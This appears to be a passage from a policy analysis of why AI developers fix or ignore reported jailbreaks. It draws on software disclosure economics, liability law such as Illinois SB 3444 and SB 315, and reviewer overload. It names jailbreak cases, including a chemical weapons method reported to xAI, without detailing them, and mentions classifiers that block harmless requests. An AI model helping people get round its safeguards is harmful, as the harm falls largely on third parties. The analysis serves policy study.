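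Government action adds to *P*, sometimes by a very large amount. If officials threaten to suspend a product and the developer would lose 20 from the suspension, it will make a fix that costs 12 even if the fix prevents only 10 in harm. Moussouris essentially argues that this happened with the new Fable classifier. Whether she is right depends on how much harm Amazon's technique could have done.

Developers may also make a fix too restrictive because some of the harm falls on users. When a classifier blocks a programmer's harmless request, the developer might lose a little revenue, but the programmer loses an afternoon of work.

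### Does publicity speed up software fixes?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, an economics paper by Arora, Telang and Xu, models how disclosure deadlines affect patches for ordinary software. A planner acting in the public interest, as CERT/CC does, sets how long a company has before a flaw becomes public. That deadline affects how quickly the company releases a patch and how good the patch is. The effect on quality may matter more for jailbreaks, since a developer can meet almost any deadline by blocking one prompt.

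Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, concluded from companies' actual behaviour that disclosure speeds up patching. A blog post on The Shape of Code, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), reanalysed their data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than those that only the company knew about. The post suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that companies fix those first.

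To allow for this, the blogger used a statistical model that accounted for severity, year and type of company. He concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35 per cent longer on average, and 63 per cent longer in a revised version. The difference was about 90 per cent for minor flaws and 13 per cent for severe ones.

However, he seems to have read his results backwards. He used a Cox model, which estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive effect means a shorter wait. His average effect for private reports is positive, so if he labelled the data correctly, companies patched those flaws faster, as the raw data also show. But the effect varies by year. His coefficients imply that the patching rate for private reports of average severity was about 30 per cent lower than for public ones in 2003, but higher in 2001 and 2002. He gives no margin of error and calls the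 quality of his model "very poor".

The reanalysis is poor evidence for or against Arora and colleagues' finding. People who find a flaw are more likely to publish it when the company is slow to fix it, so published flaws could take longer to fix even if publication helps. Google Project Zero's record before and after it set deadlines is more convincing, but that comparison also has no control group, and companies may have become better at patching for other reasons.

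Publication can also help attackers. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, therefore set out to measure its effect on attacks as well as on patches. The risk is smaller in one respect for a hosted AI model, because its users don't have to install the fix. But attackers can try to work around a partial fix.

Publicity alone probably does less to get jailbreaks fixed than the evidence from software suggests. A software company that leaves its customers' computers open to intruders may lose those customers. But the victims of a jailbreak are often not the AI developer's customers, and some customers may even prefer a model that refuses less. Publicity should work better if it reaches corporate buyers or officials, who can put more pressure on the developer.

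Software patches are also easier to measure than jailbreak fixes. A patch has a release date, so economists can calculate how long it took. A developer may block one version of a jailbreak in a week and leave another open for a year, and a study that recorded only the first date would overstate how quickly the developer fixed the problem.

### Lawsuits and the Illinois bill

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers fear a written record. Such a record could help a victim's lawyer, but so could an ignored warning. An unopened email about chemical weapons would probably shock a jury more than an engineer's note that she fixed the problem nine days later.

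The record of a jailbreak report creates the most legal risk for a developer that reads the report and then does nothing. A developer that expects to fix the jailbreak has good reason to read the report and record the fix, but one that thinks any fix will be too expensive might prefer not to know. Fear of lawsuits could therefore encourage developers to stay silent about the hardest jailbreaks and fix the easy ones quickly. However, a company that published an email address for reports would be taking a risk if its defence was that it hadn't read them.

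Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have changed this calculation. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train or cost more than $100m in computing. These developers would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a report on each model, and followed the protocol before release.

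A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1bn in property damage. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. So the shield could cover a jailbreak that helped someone build a chemical weapon, but probably not one that helped a human hacker write ransomware.

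In the model, such a law lowers *s* for the worst outcomes. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, Munis (2026) cites Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who said the law doesn't usually consider a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous. She thinks it would be very hard to prove that a developer caused such harm intentionally. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said developers would get "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement.

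The bill would also have made jailbreak reports more important as evidence. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, and a report is a good way to show that a developer knew. A developer that carelessly failed to read its reports might then have been legally safer than one that read a report and put off the fix. The duty to follow the safety protocol would not have done much to prevent this, because it applied before release and outsiders usually find jailbreaks afterwards.

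Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". When OpenAI backed away from the bill in May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI said in written testimony that the company did not support the liability shield. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, quotes her explanation that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards and had been "silent" on the shield. This is hard to accept, because developers would have to publish their protocols and reports only as a condition of getting the shield, so without it there would have been little left in the bill to support.

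OpenAI's first position suggests that it worried about liability. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave were trying to explain why xAI didn't reply to a report, and OpenAI's lobbying is weak evidence of xAI's reasons. Anthropic presumably faces similar legal risks, and it opposed the bill.

The bill made no further progress that spring. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026). Illinois lawmakers passed a stricter bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, most of SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it, so victims can't sue under it.

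From 2028, SB 315 will also require outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. This could give developers more reason to keep written records. If a developer promises in its framework to deal with jailbreak reports, it will need a record of those reports to show the auditor that it kept the promise.

### Explanations other than incentives

Some flaws stay open because nobody knows a good way to fix them. Even a developer that cared equally about everyone would leave a flaw alone if the best available fix would do more harm than good. The lack of a good fix best explains what happened with the automated attack strings and with the downloaded copies of Kimi.

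It doesn't explain why Google didn't remove the hidden characters in Gemini when competitors seemed able to. Piao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Boucher and colleagues told several companies that one invisible piece of text could disrupt their commercial language systems. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the flaw at the time.

Google's decision makes more sense if the company thought the flaw added little harm. The same belief may explain some of the silence about the poems. Anthropic also said that Amazon's technique gave attackers little, but it still built a classifier for it. If Anthropic was right about the harm, government pressure is the only good explanation for how fast it acted.

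However, a developer can't know that a jailbreak is harmless until someone has read the report, and reports may arrive faster than reviewers can read them. If 60 arrive each working day and reviewers can handle 50, the backlog will reach 1,000 after 100 working days, and a new report will wait 20 working days before anyone opens it.

Overload best explains mistakes that didn't serve the company's interests, such as OpenAI's misdirected reply to Tenable and Anthropic's closing of Rehberger's report on the file service. Anthropic's incentives had hardly changed since it fixed his earlier leak, so a hurried reviewer is a more likely cause than incentives. Earlier studies reviewed by Piao and colleagues found that people who report ordinary software bugs also complain of slow replies and disputes over severity.

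Overload also gives reviewers a reason to judge a report by its sender. If one in 200 emails from strangers describes a serious jailbreak, but one in four from CERT/CC does, an email from CERT/CC is 50 times as likely to describe one, so it makes sense to read CERT/CC's first. OpenAI may have dealt with Time Bandit the second time simply because someone read the report carefully. But a good reputation doesn't guarantee a fix, as FAR.AI has found, so the prospect of a public CERT/CC note probably also helped.

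The number of reviewers is a business decision. A developer that bears little of the harm from jailbreaks has little reason to hire people to review reports of them, and it can then truthfully say that its staff are overwhelmed. This explanation fits the chemical weapons report to xAI better than the others do. Blocking the method would have inconvenienced hardly any honest customers. The possible harm was enormous, but most of it would have fallen on people who weren't xAI's customers.
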